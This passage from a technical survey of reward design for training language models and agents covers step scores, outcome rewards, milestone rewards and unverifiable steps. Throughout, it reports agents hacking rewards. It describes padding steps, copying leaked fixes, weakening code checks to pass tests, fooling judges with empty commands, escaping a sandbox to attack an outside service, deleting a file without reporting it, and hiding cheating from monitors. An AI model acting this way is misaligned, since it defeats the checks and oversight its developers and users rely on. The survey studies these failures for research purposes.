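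This rule led to another exploit. If a long step contains a mistake near its end, the whole step earns nothing. The model could get most of that text rewarded by splitting it into many short steps, and the number of steps grew. The researchers then withheld the reward from a stretch of text just before the mistake, as long as the problem statement. The text that the model has split off then earns nothing if it is shorter than that stretch. The researchers acknowledge that this length is a rule of thumb and that the method still depends on how the model numbers its steps.

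With this change, for each of three models, the method beat GRPO on final answers by 1.4 to 1.9 points, averaged over eight benchmarks. Adding the average step score to the final reward did worse than GRPO for all three.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the sum and change what goes into it. Their scorer, CRM, estimates the probability hₜ that step t takes the solution into a state from which it can no longer succeed, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is log(1 − hₜ). Adding up logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the total is

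log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)]

which is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the answer is right. If the four steps of the right answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 of being sound, the product is 0.58 and the total reward is −0.54. A harmless filler step has a probability near 1 and a reward near 0, so it cannot raise the total.

Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the probability as the potential. The guarantee for shaping requires the potential to return to zero at the end, but CRM does not reset it, because CRM is meant to work without a reward for the final answer and a reset would leave nothing to learn from. The total reward is therefore the scorer's score for the whole answer, spread over its steps, and a policy can still exploit errors in that score.

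In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained without checking its answers and averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks with CRM, compared with 42.2% with PURE and 36.9% with an ordinary scorer. Training on final answers alone averaged 43.7%. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and the scorer had learned from Math-Shepherd data, whose labels depend on known answers. With the ordinary scorer, the model's reward rose sharply as it filled its answers with repeated lines. Taking the logarithm of ordinary scores led to very short answers and lower accuracy, as did using CRM's probabilities without the logarithm.

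*VeriGate* uses step scores only when a group's final results give GRPO no training signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the final results alone. If every answer is wrong, *VeriGate* adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps. It then subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation of the sums to get the step's credit. This case was common for a 1.5B model, whose sampled answers were all wrong on 46% of MATH problems before training and still on 40% after one pass of GRPO.

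Its reported gains of about 20% for a 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model are averages of relative improvements. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Most of the improvement seems to come from using step scores only on failed groups. When step scores were used on every problem, the 1.5B model's average fell from 27.8% to 21.7%, below the 24.8% of plain GRPO.

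Within a failed group, summation can still favour filler. Suppose an honest attempt has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the only other answer is the one with 40 steps at 0.3. The sums run from 2.8 down to 0.2 for the honest attempt and from 12 down to 0.3 for the filler, and the average over all 44 steps is about 5.7. Training would encourage the first 21 filler steps and discourage the entire honest attempt. *VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change when every sum in a group is shifted or scaled by the same amount, but the proof doesn't cover an answer that is merely longer than the others. The small model's cap of 512 tokens per answer probably limited such padding.

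The same study also used a second scorer, Math-Shepherd's, to detect hacking. One version of the small model was trained on problems that the small model had consistently failed, using the product of its step scores as a reward and giving no reward for the final answer. Its answers averaged 0.51 from the training scorer and 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's. The *VeriGate* version's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Each version got fewer than 2% of these problems right.

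## Rewarding only the final result

Because policies exploit step scores so readily, a designer may prefer to reward only a final result that passes a check. The case for this rests on three premises: checking the result leaves fewer openings to exploit, step scores are hard to define and maintain, and a correct result usually means that the policy reached it in an acceptable way. The last premise is the weakest, especially for agents that write software.

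### One check instead of many

An answer with 40 filler steps gives a step scorer 40 chances to be wrong, and the policy can always add more steps. Checking only the final answer takes one judgement however long the working is, so padding earns nothing. If the check compares a number with the known answer, a policy that can't solve the problem has to guess the answer or remember it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in 1,000 tries. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right one time in four, so the reward is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

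Outcome rewards can also teach a lot when the starting model already succeeds sometimes. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero without first showing it examples of human reasoning. The reward came from fixed rules that checked its final answers and the format of its responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write longer solutions and revisit its mistakes without a specific reward for either. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, which the reward did not penalize. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered scores.

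The premise is less reliable for agents, because a language model answering a mathematics problem can only write text, while an agent can act on everything around the check, including the files, the network and sometimes the scoring program itself. A benchmark score is much like an outcome reward, and in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used past incidents of reward hacking to identify eight recurring kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks. A designer who replaces many step scores with one check therefore still has to secure the whole environment.

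### DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning step scores

DeepSeek lists process reward models, which score intermediate steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a small step in general reasoning and determining whether an intermediate step was correct. Labels from models might be poor, and human labelling would not scale. It also argued that a learned step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek granted that such scorers help rank finished answers and guide a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation and complexity in large-scale reinforcement learning.

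Later work has weakened the objections about definitions and labels. PRIME learns a reward for every token from outcome labels alone, so nobody has to define or label steps. On ProcessBench, a general reasoning model from 2024 was already good at finding the first error in a solution. DeepSeek's claim about hacking has held up better. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone all eventually exploited those scores. Methods that avoid a collapse have usually beaten outcome rewards by only a few percentage points.

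The Chinese company Xiaomi also mainly rewards whole attempts. Its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models, with coding making up 68% of the tasks. For coding, automated tests determine whether an attempt succeeded, and other models then grade the whole attempt. Xiaomi penalizes individual parts of an attempt only for faults such as malformed tool calls. It uses information about how the agent worked, but doesn't add up scores for steps.

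### Right answers without a derivation

About half of the solutions that reached the right answer to ProcessBench's olympiad-level problems contained a wrong step, and an outcome reward would give those solutions full credit.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in such solutions into types, with human verification. One type is the *miracle step*, an abrupt jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. In the decagon problem, a model might count the diagonals of a square, apply a wrong formula to larger polygons and then conclude that the total is 35.

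Their probing experiments suggested a strong association with memorisation, in which the model seems to recall the answer instead of deriving it. This association doesn't rule out other causes, and a model might also do some valid reasoning without writing it down. But if the answer comes from memory, an outcome reward reinforces recall, which will fail on new problems.

One of their measures shows how large the gap between right answers and sound reasoning can be. The usual score, pass@1,024, counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts reaches the right answer. This is very generous on the AIME, where a model that picked numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64% chance of passing each problem. A verified version counts only attempts whose reasoning is also sound.

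Yuan and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a *rubric reward*. A trained model compares the entire solution with a list of criteria written for that problem and gives it one score from 0 to 1, deducting for logical flaws. Training on this score outperformed training on outcomes alone across four mathematics benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, verified pass@1,024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6% (from about 8 of the 30 problems to about 19), and miracle steps became 71% less common.

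A model cannot raise its reward just by adding steps, because the whole solution receives a single score. But a person or a model has to write criteria for every problem, and the grader is still a learned reward. A policy that trains against it for long enough may learn to write steps that only look like a derivation.

### Agents that fetch a published fix

Developers often train coding agents on bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The agent receives an old version of the code and a description of the bug, and it earns the reward if its repair passes the tests. The real fix is often available online, so an agent with network access can copy it.

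*MiMo-V2.6* documents this in five projects. Asked to repair an old version of the testing tool pytest, the agent installed a newer release and read the corrected code. To fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, it downloaded the current version of the faulty file. It copied the latest code of the plotting library Matplotlib and read the history of the original bug report for the web framework Django. For the documentation tool Sphinx, it looked for newer releases after reasoning that "The issue is likely fixed in later versions".

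A sensible professional programmer would do most of these things. If the user only wants working software, looking up an existing fix is as legitimate as AlphaGo's unusual moves were. But Xiaomi wanted the agents to learn how to work out a repair from the bug report and the code they were given. For that purpose, they had to work out the repair themselves, and they skipped that step.

The company tried to make the shortcut impossible before training started. It removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that might contain the solution, and deleted all project history after the version the agent received. It also restricted network access and told the agent not to retrieve existing solutions. Then a separate *hack agent* searched the environments for remaining leaks. It found many that the developers had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more weaknesses.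 The developers repeated the process until the hack agent could no longer exploit any environment.

Xiaomi also took attempts in which the model had cheated and made it reflect on the faulty reasoning, rewrite that part and continue properly. The developers added these corrected attempts to a training stage before reinforcement learning and found that the model behaved better.

During reinforcement learning, a grader looked for attempts that relied on a leaked answer and set their reward to zero. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but with about 25,000 attempts in each update, 2% would still be about 500. The figure also excludes any cheating the grader missed.

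Isolating the agents is hard. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI agents working on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym in July 2026 escaped an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

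### Passing the tests with poor code

Even an agent that writes its own repair can pass the tests in a way its user would dislike. When Xiaomi trained a model using only test results as the reward, the model increasingly hid errors, loosened input checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. These changes made the code more likely to pass but harder to maintain.

More exact tests are part of the remedy. Xiaomi also trains agents to reproduce known security flaws by making a program crash. A complex program may crash in dozens of other ways, so the agent earns its reward only if both the type of error and its location match the original report. For office tasks, the tests also check for unwanted changes to unrelated files.

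Tests still can't measure everything that makes a repair good. For some coding tasks on which the model often succeeds, Xiaomi therefore multiplies the test result by two grades:

reward = test result × quality of the solution × quality of the agent's conduct

Suppose an attempt passes the tests and is graded 0.9 for the solution and 0.5 for conduct. Its reward is 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An attempt that fails the tests gets no reward, however careful the agent seemed, so the agent cannot earn reward through good conduct alone, as it could if step scores were summed.

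For its other coding tasks, the company keeps the pass-or-fail reward and redistributes the advantage among the attempts that passed. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has −0.5. If the grader gives two of the passing attempts a quality factor of 1 and the other two a factor of 0.5, their advantages become about 0.67 and 0.33. The passing attempts' total stays at 2 and the failures stay at −0.5, so a failed attempt can never have a higher advantage than a passing one.

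In a comparison on coding tasks, this grading kept the number of turns roughly stable, while without it attempts became much longer and more of them reached the length limit. Repairs made with the grading also tended to be smaller and more precise. However, graders used 12.7% of the reinforcement learning budget for the larger model, or about $330,000, so a developer who gives up step scores may still spend a lot on judging how the agent worked.

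### How often agents take shortcuts

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. Each agent had to raise its score on a public test set, and a hidden test set showed whether the improvement was real.

In one task, many rows of data come from the same source, such as one device, and each source has a fixed offset that the other data do not reveal. If a device reads 5 units too high, for example, an agent can discover this by averaging the device's known readings, and can then predict its other readings very well. This method scores highly on the public test set, which contains the same devices as the training data, but fails on the hidden set, which contains only new devices. In the second task, the training data contain near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report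 that there is nothing to learn.

Two judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking on average. Rates by agent ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments at all, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate depended as much on the task as on the agent. Agents used the shortcut in 82.5% of runs with shared sources, used the near-copies in 72.5% of runs where they were available, and manufactured a gain in 16.3% of runs with coin flips.

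Half the runs included a rule that warned against such shortcuts. The rule lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, which fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often with the rule than without it. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

For the half of the runs without the rule, one could argue that the agents were only following instructions, since the prompt asked for a high public score. Hoang's chess experiment showed how much an unstated rule can matter. But the other half of the runs included the rule, so the argument fails there. Another judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs where they cheated.

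Other tests have produced much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that required a series of tool calls and offered more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. In its cybersecurity tests, a model cheats if it leaves the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models, each run 475 times.

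Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity challenges. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. The effect was far larger than in BaitBench, perhaps because a model can easily recognise and avoid a forbidden web search, whereas averaging the readings from one device looks like ordinary data analysis. But some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system, and four models cheated more when told not to.

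| Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues | Runs that used a planted shortcut | 57.1% on average |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman | Exploits in tasks with several tool calls | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI's tests, The Next Web | Runs that broke the limits of a cybersecurity task | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Cybersecurity challenges, Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating, without a warning | 37.1% |

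GPT-5.4 cheated in 50.0% of its BaitBench runs and 14.1% of its runs in AISI's tests, so much of the spread in cheating rates must come from the tests rather than the models. BaitBench puts a shortcut in every task, and no honest method can match the shortcut's score. Researchers also calculate the rates differently. Kouremetis found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but those passes make up only about 15% of all attempts, which is close to the highest rate in AISI's tests.

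It also matters whether a cheating rate counts attempts or successes. In SWE-Marathon, a software benchmark from June 2026, agents tried to cheat many times, but none of the attempts earned a reward. The attempts themselves are worrying for users, but successes matter more to a designer using an outcome reward, because training reinforces only cheating that earns a reward.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The figures appear to come from the AI safety company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not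 report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but this imprecision cannot explain a gap between 4% and 60%.

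The best current models seem to cheat much less in ordinary tasks. The seven agents in BaitBench are older, so its 57.1% figure is a poor guide to how the newer models behave. But a model with a low average over 25 scenarios may still cheat often in one of them. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the lowest rate, used a chess engine in all 20 of its games when only winning counted toward its score.

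A November 2026 experiment also found frequent cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

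Models don't reliably reveal that they have cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72% of cheating episodes. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Why punishing detected cheating can backfire

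Penalising detected cheating teaches a policy to avoid detection as well as cheating. Suppose an undetected cheat scores 1, a detected one scores −1, and an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. If the detector catches 90% of crude cheats and 20% of subtle ones, a crude cheat scores −0.8 on average, an honest attempt 0.3 and a subtle cheat 0.6. Training would then replace crude cheating with subtle cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they penalised a coding model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Giving detected cheats zero reward, as Xiaomi does, is milder but leaves the same incentive, because a subtle cheat still scores 0.8 on average. Fixing a loophole removes the reward for exploiting it, but developers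 can fix only the loopholes they know about.

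## Milestones for software agents

A robot that puts objects in drawers goes through the same stages every time, so a designer can write one reward machine and use it for every attempt. But a software agent asked to fix a bug may reproduce the error first or go straight to a file likely to contain the bug, and the next bug needs different milestones. With thousands of training tasks, a person or a program has to produce milestones for each task and then work out which of the agent's actions belong to which milestone.

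Single tool calls make poor milestones. An agent may run the same test command first to reproduce a bug and later to confirm the repair, and rewarding every call that runs without an error would encourage useless calls. Researchers have instead tried basing milestones on subgoals that a strong model writes in advance, statistics from the agent's own attempts, and formal conditions that each stage must meet.

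### Subgoals from a planning model

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train agents to do tasks on websites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the instruction and the first web page, then writes a fixed number of subgoals, four in the published examples. If the task is to report the total of an invoice, the subgoals are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and find the total. The same model later checks which subgoals each attempt completed.

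These subgoals predict success fairly well, but requiring an agent to complete them would be a bad idea. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task. However, only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, partly because the agent sometimes found a valid route that the planner had not included.

The training method, MiRA, therefore turns the subgoals into a progress estimate. It labels successful attempts by drawing a straight line between the moments when subgoals were completed. Suppose an attempt completes the first two of three subgoals on steps 2 and 4 and ends on step 9. Its progress is 1/3 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 4, and then rises evenly to 1 at step 9. A network learns to predict this progress, P, and the reward for a step becomes

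r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3.

This progress reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it omits the discount and doesn't subtract the accumulated progress at the end. An agent that gives up at P = 0.75 therefore keeps a total of about 0.2. After training, the agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after imitation alone, but the share of attempts that ended on the wrong page or with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw this increase in all their trained agents and attribute it to the high reward for ending a task successfully and to a final judge that often fails to detect mistakes in the answer. The progress reward that a failed attempt keeps may also contribute.

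On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 website tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 30.9% after imitation to 43.0%. Without the progress reward, but with the rest of the method unchanged, success levelled off at about 35%. The progress reward therefore seems to account for about 8 points. Its weight has to be right, as a test on separate validation tasks shows:

| Weight of progress, α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
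|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With α at 0.5 or above, the agent did worse than with no progress reward, and discounting may explain why. MiRA's discount factor is 0.9, so a success on step 20 is worth only about 0.14 at the start of the attempt. With α at 0.8, completing the first of four subgoals within two steps is worth about 0.19. An agent can therefore earn more from a quick start than from succeeding, even though a failed attempt can collect at most 0.8 in undiscounted progress rewards, less than the 1 for success.

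### Milestones inferred from attempts

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies milestones without a planning model. The policy tries each task eight times, and the method merges the attempts into a graph of the states they visited. States on successful attempts are candidate milestones, and states that recur only in failed attempts are candidate traps. Training then gives extra credit for steps towards a milestone and less credit for steps towards a trap.

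Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, and five attempts, including all four successful ones, open a certain product page. The attempts that open the page have a success rate of 80%, 30 points above the group's average, so the page looks like a milestone. But a successful attempt can pass through many states that contributed nothing. In one success on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent had chosen the right colour, size and fit by its eighth turn. It then spent 19 turns clicking on things that didn't change the page before it bought the product.

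An ablation shows how much it matters to sort useful states from the rest. The baseline, GraphGPO, gives a step credit according to how close it leads to a successful final state. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text form, tested here on unfamiliar layouts:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| With every discovered milestone weighted equally | 89.7% | 73.8% |
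| With milestones weighted by their record of success | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| With a further check for local progress | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Adding milestones without judging their reliability did slightly worse than adding none. The final check tests whether entering a state brings the agent closer to the goal, and whether the step into it succeeded more often than other steps from the same place. This removes states that successful attempts merely happened to visit.

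The differences are small, given that each method was trained only once and tested on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The size of the gain on WebShop is also uncertain, because GraphGPO's developers had reported 78.7%, as high as the full method's result, while Qian and colleagues got 74.8% when they retrained GraphGPO under shared settings.

Like MiRA's reward, this one lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because it gives credit for moving towards a milestone without subtracting credit for moving away. The approach also finds no milestones when all eight attempts fail, and it needs attempts that pass through the same states. In these two environments, about 74% of steps began in a state that several attempts shared, but two agents editing a large program will seldom produce exactly the same files.

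### Stages with written conditions

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) specifies the milestones for programming and terminal tasks in the formal language Lean. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan in English. A larger model translates the plan into a graph of stages, each with a *pre-condition*, which must hold when the agent enters the stage, and a *post-condition*, which must hold when it leaves. For a bug, the usual stages are exploring the code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, verifying the fix and submitting the patch. The post-condition for reproducing the bug is that the agent's script shows the reported failure.

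After the attempt, a model assigns each step to a stage based on that step and the ones around it. The agent may return to an earlier stage if the plan allows it. Lean or Python code checks the conditions a program can decide. A model judge checks the rest, such as whether a change addresses the cause of the bug, and must cite evidence from the attempt.

The formal guarantee covers only how the individual judgements combine. Models still translate the plan, divide the attempt into stages and judge many of the conditions. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, audited 1,200 attempts and found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the assignments to stages and 4.8% of the stage verdicts. Wang and colleagues reviewed 180 of the audit's decisions and disagreed with one.

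An agent in training may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a post-condition requires repeated attempts to fix the program and test it again. The agent can run the same test several times, change nothing in between, and give the judge the impression that it has been fixing and retrying. To prevent such rituals, code inspects every step and marks it as empty if the agent:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
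- runs a command that only waits or exits
- prints fixed text
- runs a script that only prints fixed text
- makes no tool call before the final step
- reruns a command within a stage without having changed anything.

These rules can lower the reward when a step is empty but never raise it when a step looks useful, so the agent can't earn reward by producing steps that pass them. The rules can still penalize a necessary step, such as waiting for a server to start, or miss an empty one, such as a trivial edit between two test runs.

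### The reward for each step

The formula combines two numbers. The outcome is 1 if the attempt passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails. The stage verdict is 1 if the step's stage meets its post-condition and −1 otherwise. The reward for an ordinary step is

- outcome + 0.5 × stage verdict, if the attempt succeeds
- outcome + 0.2 × stage verdict, if the attempt fails.

For an empty step, the reward is this number or −1, whichever is lower.

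The full formula applies only when none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. In all other groups, every step receives only the outcome reward, so stage verdicts have no effect. The main training runs used groups of 32 attempts. When all 32 fail or all 32 pass, the outcome alone gives GRPO no learning signal, and Wang and colleagues consider outcome rewards a less stable signal at high pass rates.

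In a successful attempt with every stage complete, each ordinary step earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. In a failed attempt with every stage complete, each earns −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The other cases are:

| Step | Stage complete | Stage incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, successful attempt | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary step, failed attempt | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Empty step, successful attempt | −1 | −1 |
| Empty step, failed attempt | −1 | −1.2 |

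A failed attempt with perfect stages therefore cannot outrank a success through its ordinary steps, since −0.8 is well below 0.5. This holds for any two weights that add up to less than 2, and here they add up to 0.7. A longer failed attempt doesn't close the gap either, because training averages over the steps in a stage instead of adding them up. Empty steps are the exception, because a success with every stage complete would average less than −0.8 if more than 92% of its steps were empty.

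The ranking may not hold once the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, because it compares each step only with steps from the same stage in other attempts. If only failed attempts enter a stage, the best of them gets a positive advantage there. If only successful attempts enter another stage, an attempt that leaves that stage incomplete gets a negative advantage. Training can therefore encourage a step from a failed attempt and discourage one from a successful attempt in the same group, which makes sense only if the verdicts are right.

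The small weights also do little to limit the influence of the stage verdicts when every attempt fails. Suppose half the steps in a stage earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2 would give the same advantages, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

The penalty for empty steps is weak in these groups too. Suppose nine attempts each take four honest steps and leave a stage incomplete, earning −1.2 per step. A tenth runs a test once, reruns it three times and fools the judge. The first run earns −0.8 and each rerun earns −1. The average over all 40 steps is about −1.18, so training would encourage the reruns. Changing the penalty from −1 to −1.2 would put the reruns just below the average. Wang and colleagues saw almost none of this behaviour with the penalty in place,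 so the flaw may rarely matter.

The agent also writes the plan that the judge grades it against, so it might learn to write easy plans. The designers guard against this by training the planning part only on the outcome. As a result, when every attempt fails, easy and demanding plans both receive −1.

### Which gains come from the stage rewards

Wang and colleagues tested four models before and after training. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports, and the two versions of TerminalBench each contain 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands:

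| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.0 | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 44.0% → 64.2% | 19.3% → 32.8% | 16.1% → 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 83.0% → 84.2% | 64.7% → 68.2% | 69.6% → 77.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27B | 70.0% → 74.0% | 45.6% → 53.6% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 304B | not given | not given | 67.3% → 72.9% |

These gains include whatever the models would have learned from outcomes alone. In a shorter bug-fixing experiment with the 9B model, outcome-only GRPO improved for 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its starting level by the 20th. The full system improved throughout and reached 56.0% after 30 updates, but the baseline's collapse made it easy to beat. The full system also stayed ahead of outcome-only GRPO during 80 updates on terminal tasks.

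The full system reached only 49.4% on bug fixing without the penalty for empty steps. The agent learned to satisfy the judge by running placeholder commands and rereading the same files. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the version with the penalty almost never did. Planning without training raised success only from 42.4% to 44.0%, which could be chance.

No experiment removed only the stage rewards. The penalty can be credited with 6.6 points of the lead over outcome-only training, though much of that comes from preventing a problem that the stage rewards create. The rest of the lead comes from the combination of stage rewards, penalties and the comparison of steps by stage. MiRA's 8-point difference is better evidence that milestones themselves help, because that ablation removed only the progress reward.

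Stage rewards can reflect progress that the final outcome does not. At four points in its training, the 27B model tried to write text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every legal next position. It completed 2 of 8 stages, then 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and 5 of 5. Only the last attempt passed all four tests, and the outcome was −1 for each of the first three.

The verdicts in this case were also too lenient. In the second attempt, the agent wrote a filter to remove moves that leave the king in check, but miscounted the distance of a knight's move. The judge accepted the stage, even though this mistake caused two of the three failed tests. In the third attempt, the plan omitted the rule that a king may not castle out of check, so the agent's castling rules met the plan's condition but failed two tests.

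### A bonus for speed

Designers may also want to reward an agent for finishing quickly. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, compared four rewards for a small model that solves security exercises on Linux machines. An attempt lasts at most 20 rounds, each consisting of one response from the model and the tool calls it contains. Success earns 1 and failure −1. The first bonus adds 1 − (rounds used)/20 to a success, and the second adds up to 0.1 for using less computing time. Success on unseen machines was:

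| Reward | Within 5 rounds, best version | Within 20 rounds, best version | Within 20 rounds, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus made the agent much faster at its best, but lowered its final success rate by 8 points, with or without the time bonus. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so either drop alone could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for both. Success on the training machines stayed high under all four rewards. Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus taught a shortcut: agents often tried familiar methods in their first round, before seeing any evidence that those methods would work on that machine.

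Every success still earned more than every failure, but the bonus could make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a careful agent always succeeds on round 15, which earns 1.25. A correct guess succeeds on round 3 and earns 1.85, while a wrong guess ruins the attempt and earns −1. If the guess works on 80% of the training machines, guessing earns 1.28 on average, slightly more than the careful agent's 1.25. Without the bonus, guessing would average 0.6 and being careful would earn 1. The agent that learned to guess does worse on new machines, where the familiar guess works less often.

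The time bonus did no such harm, but it was at most a tenth as large, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from measuring time instead of rounds or from the smaller bonus. Normann and colleagues also considered rewarding intermediate progress but decided against it because they had no reliable way to verify progress across different kinds of exercise.

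## Steps that no one can check

All the remedies so far need a way to tell good work from bad, even if only by testing the final result. A step is *unverifiable* if no practical test can tell whether it is good when the learner takes it. Choosing a research direction is a clear example, because its value may not be clear for years. A plan for reorganising a large program may look sensible until someone carries it out. An informal lemma, which is a claim in a proof stated in ordinary prose without a full argument, can take an expert days to check.

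Whether a step counts as uncheckable depends on the time available to check it as well as on the step itself. A mathematician may spend a week checking a lemma in an important paper, but a training run may need verdicts on a million lemmas. Designers have several substitutes for a direct check, but none works for every kind of step.

### Waiting for the result

A designer can judge a step by its results, as scorers trained on sampled continuations do, but those results depend partly on luck. Suppose half of the research directions a system proposes are good, and that good directions succeed 30% of the time and poor ones 10%. Then 25% of the successes come from poor directions, and 44% of the failures come from good ones.

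Luck averages out over enough attempts. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 30% success rate from a 10% one takes about 60 attempts at each direction. A language model can make that many attempts at a mathematics problem in minutes, but nobody can repeat a year-long project 60 times.

Averaging also doesn't correct for a bad step that reliably leads to a good result, such as a miracle step or the false reason for halving in the decagon solution. If the learner can influence how people measure success, waiting will also reward it for doing so. A research direction that produces impressive but wrong results would look like a good choice until somebody found the mistake.

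### Asking a judge

A person or a model can judge the step as soon as the learner takes it. The learner is then rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not the step is right. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and 30% of the learner's honest plans are good. The judge will approve 41% of the honest plans. If some style of writing gets any plan approved 60% of the time, training will favour that style, even if none of the plans would work.

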